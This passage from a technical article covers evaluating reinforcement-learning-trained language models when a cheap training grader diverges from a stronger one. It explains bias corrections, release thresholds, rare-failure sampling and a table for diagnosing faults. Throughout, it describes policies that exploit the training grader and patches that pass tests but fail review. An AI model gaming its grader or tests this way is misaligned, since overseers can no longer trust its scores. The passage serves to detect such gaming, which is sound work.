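Training against the weaker grader makes this failure likely, because it favours responses that the grader overrates. In the medical dropout experiment, the ordinary run ended with a proxy score of 72 percent. Subtracting the early gap of 29 points would have given an estimate of 43 percent, but the stronger grader's score was about 28 percent. The old correction would have shown a large improvement when the stronger grader's score had fallen.

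Comparisons between methods have the same problem. The proxy score was too high by 0.29 for the ordinary GRPO run and by 0.23 for the STAR-GRPO run, so subtracting the same correction from both would still have ranked the wrong run first.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend testing the old correction on a small sample of each new model's responses, graded by the expensive method. If the correction fails, the evaluator should fit a new one or make no claim about the model's absolute quality. A small sample makes this test rough. With 100 grades and a standard deviation of 0.45, the standard error is 0.045, so the test would usually miss a shift of 0.05. Errors can also cancel in the average, for example if the grader overrates long answers and underrates short ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest dividing the responses into ten bands by score and testing each band separately.

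### Approving a release

A release decision depends on how good the model is, as well as whether it beats an earlier version. If the developers require a truth score of 0.30, the corrected estimate of 0.32 doesn't establish that the model meets the requirement, because its interval extends down to 0.27. Halving the standard error would take 1,200 expensive grades, four times the current number.

Coverage matters most at this stage, because users will judge the model on things that no criterion mentions. A stronger grader that uses the training rubric omits the same things as the proxy. Evaluators therefore need at least one assessment made without the rubric, and experts should review some of the answers, with enough time to check them. Passing an automatic check is seldom enough even in programming. In METR's study, maintainers rejected most of the patches that passed the tests.

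An average can also hide rare, serious failures. If one response in 1,000 contains dangerous advice, a random sample of 300 has a 74 percent chance of including none of these responses. Even a sample of 300 with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of 1 percent. Developers should therefore set a separate minimum score for each critical criterion and search for prompts that cause failures. They should leave the results of that search out of the average because those prompts are not a random sample.

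### Finding the cause of a fault

Diagnosis requires scores from both the training grader and a stronger grader on the same responses. Suppose both graders have scored two checkpoints, and each grader's score changed between them by more than chance would explain.

| Proxy score | Truth score | Possible explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Real improvement, or a fault that both graders miss | Grade without the rubric, then human review |
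| Rises | Falls | The policy exploits the training grader, or the stronger grader misjudges its new style | A strong grader from another family |
| Falls | Rises | The training grader refuses good answers, or the stronger grader has become too generous | Scores per criterion, then human review of the disagreements |
| Falls | Falls | Training has become unstable, or something in the setup has changed | Read the responses, and check their length and format |

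When both scores rise, the rubric is the first thing to suspect, since both graders use it. If strong graders without the rubric also prefer the newer checkpoint, the improvement is probably real. If they prefer the older one, a better training grader won't solve the problem, and the developers should check which criteria the rubric is missing and how the score combines the ones it has.

When the proxy rises and the truth score falls, a strong grader from another developer can show which to doubt. If its scores also fall, the policy is probably exploiting the training grader. If its scores rise with the proxy, the grader that produced the truth score may be wrong, or the two strong graders may favor different qualities, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna did with long science answers. People then have to decide what they want from an answer.

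Training on a proxy usually raises its score, so a proxy score that falls while the truth score rises needs an explanation. A strong KL penalty or a method such as STAR-GRPO could cause this by making the policy less likely to produce responses that the proxy overrates. A new version of the training grader could also cause it, which the evaluator can test by regrading the old responses. If both scores fall, the evaluator can often find the reason by reading the responses. In one run by Ye and Benton, the expert score dropped sharply around step 700 because the stories had become extremely long and switched between languages.

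Once the evaluator knows which grader to believe, scores per criterion help locate a fault. In the medical dropout experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with half the criteria dropped met more criteria at step 600 than the one trained on the full rubric, by up to 3.6 points overall. The difference was 12.7 points on criteria about taking the user's context into account and at most 4 on the other clinical and communication criteria. Exploiting the full rubric evidently hurt the model most where an answer has to fit the particular user. In science, both models met only 0.5 percent of the criteria that require citations, which the average score doesn't show.

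Human review is most useful on responses where the graders disagree, because each one tests a specific explanation. Those responses can't reveal mistakes that all the graders share, so reviewers should also spend some time on responses where all the graders agree.
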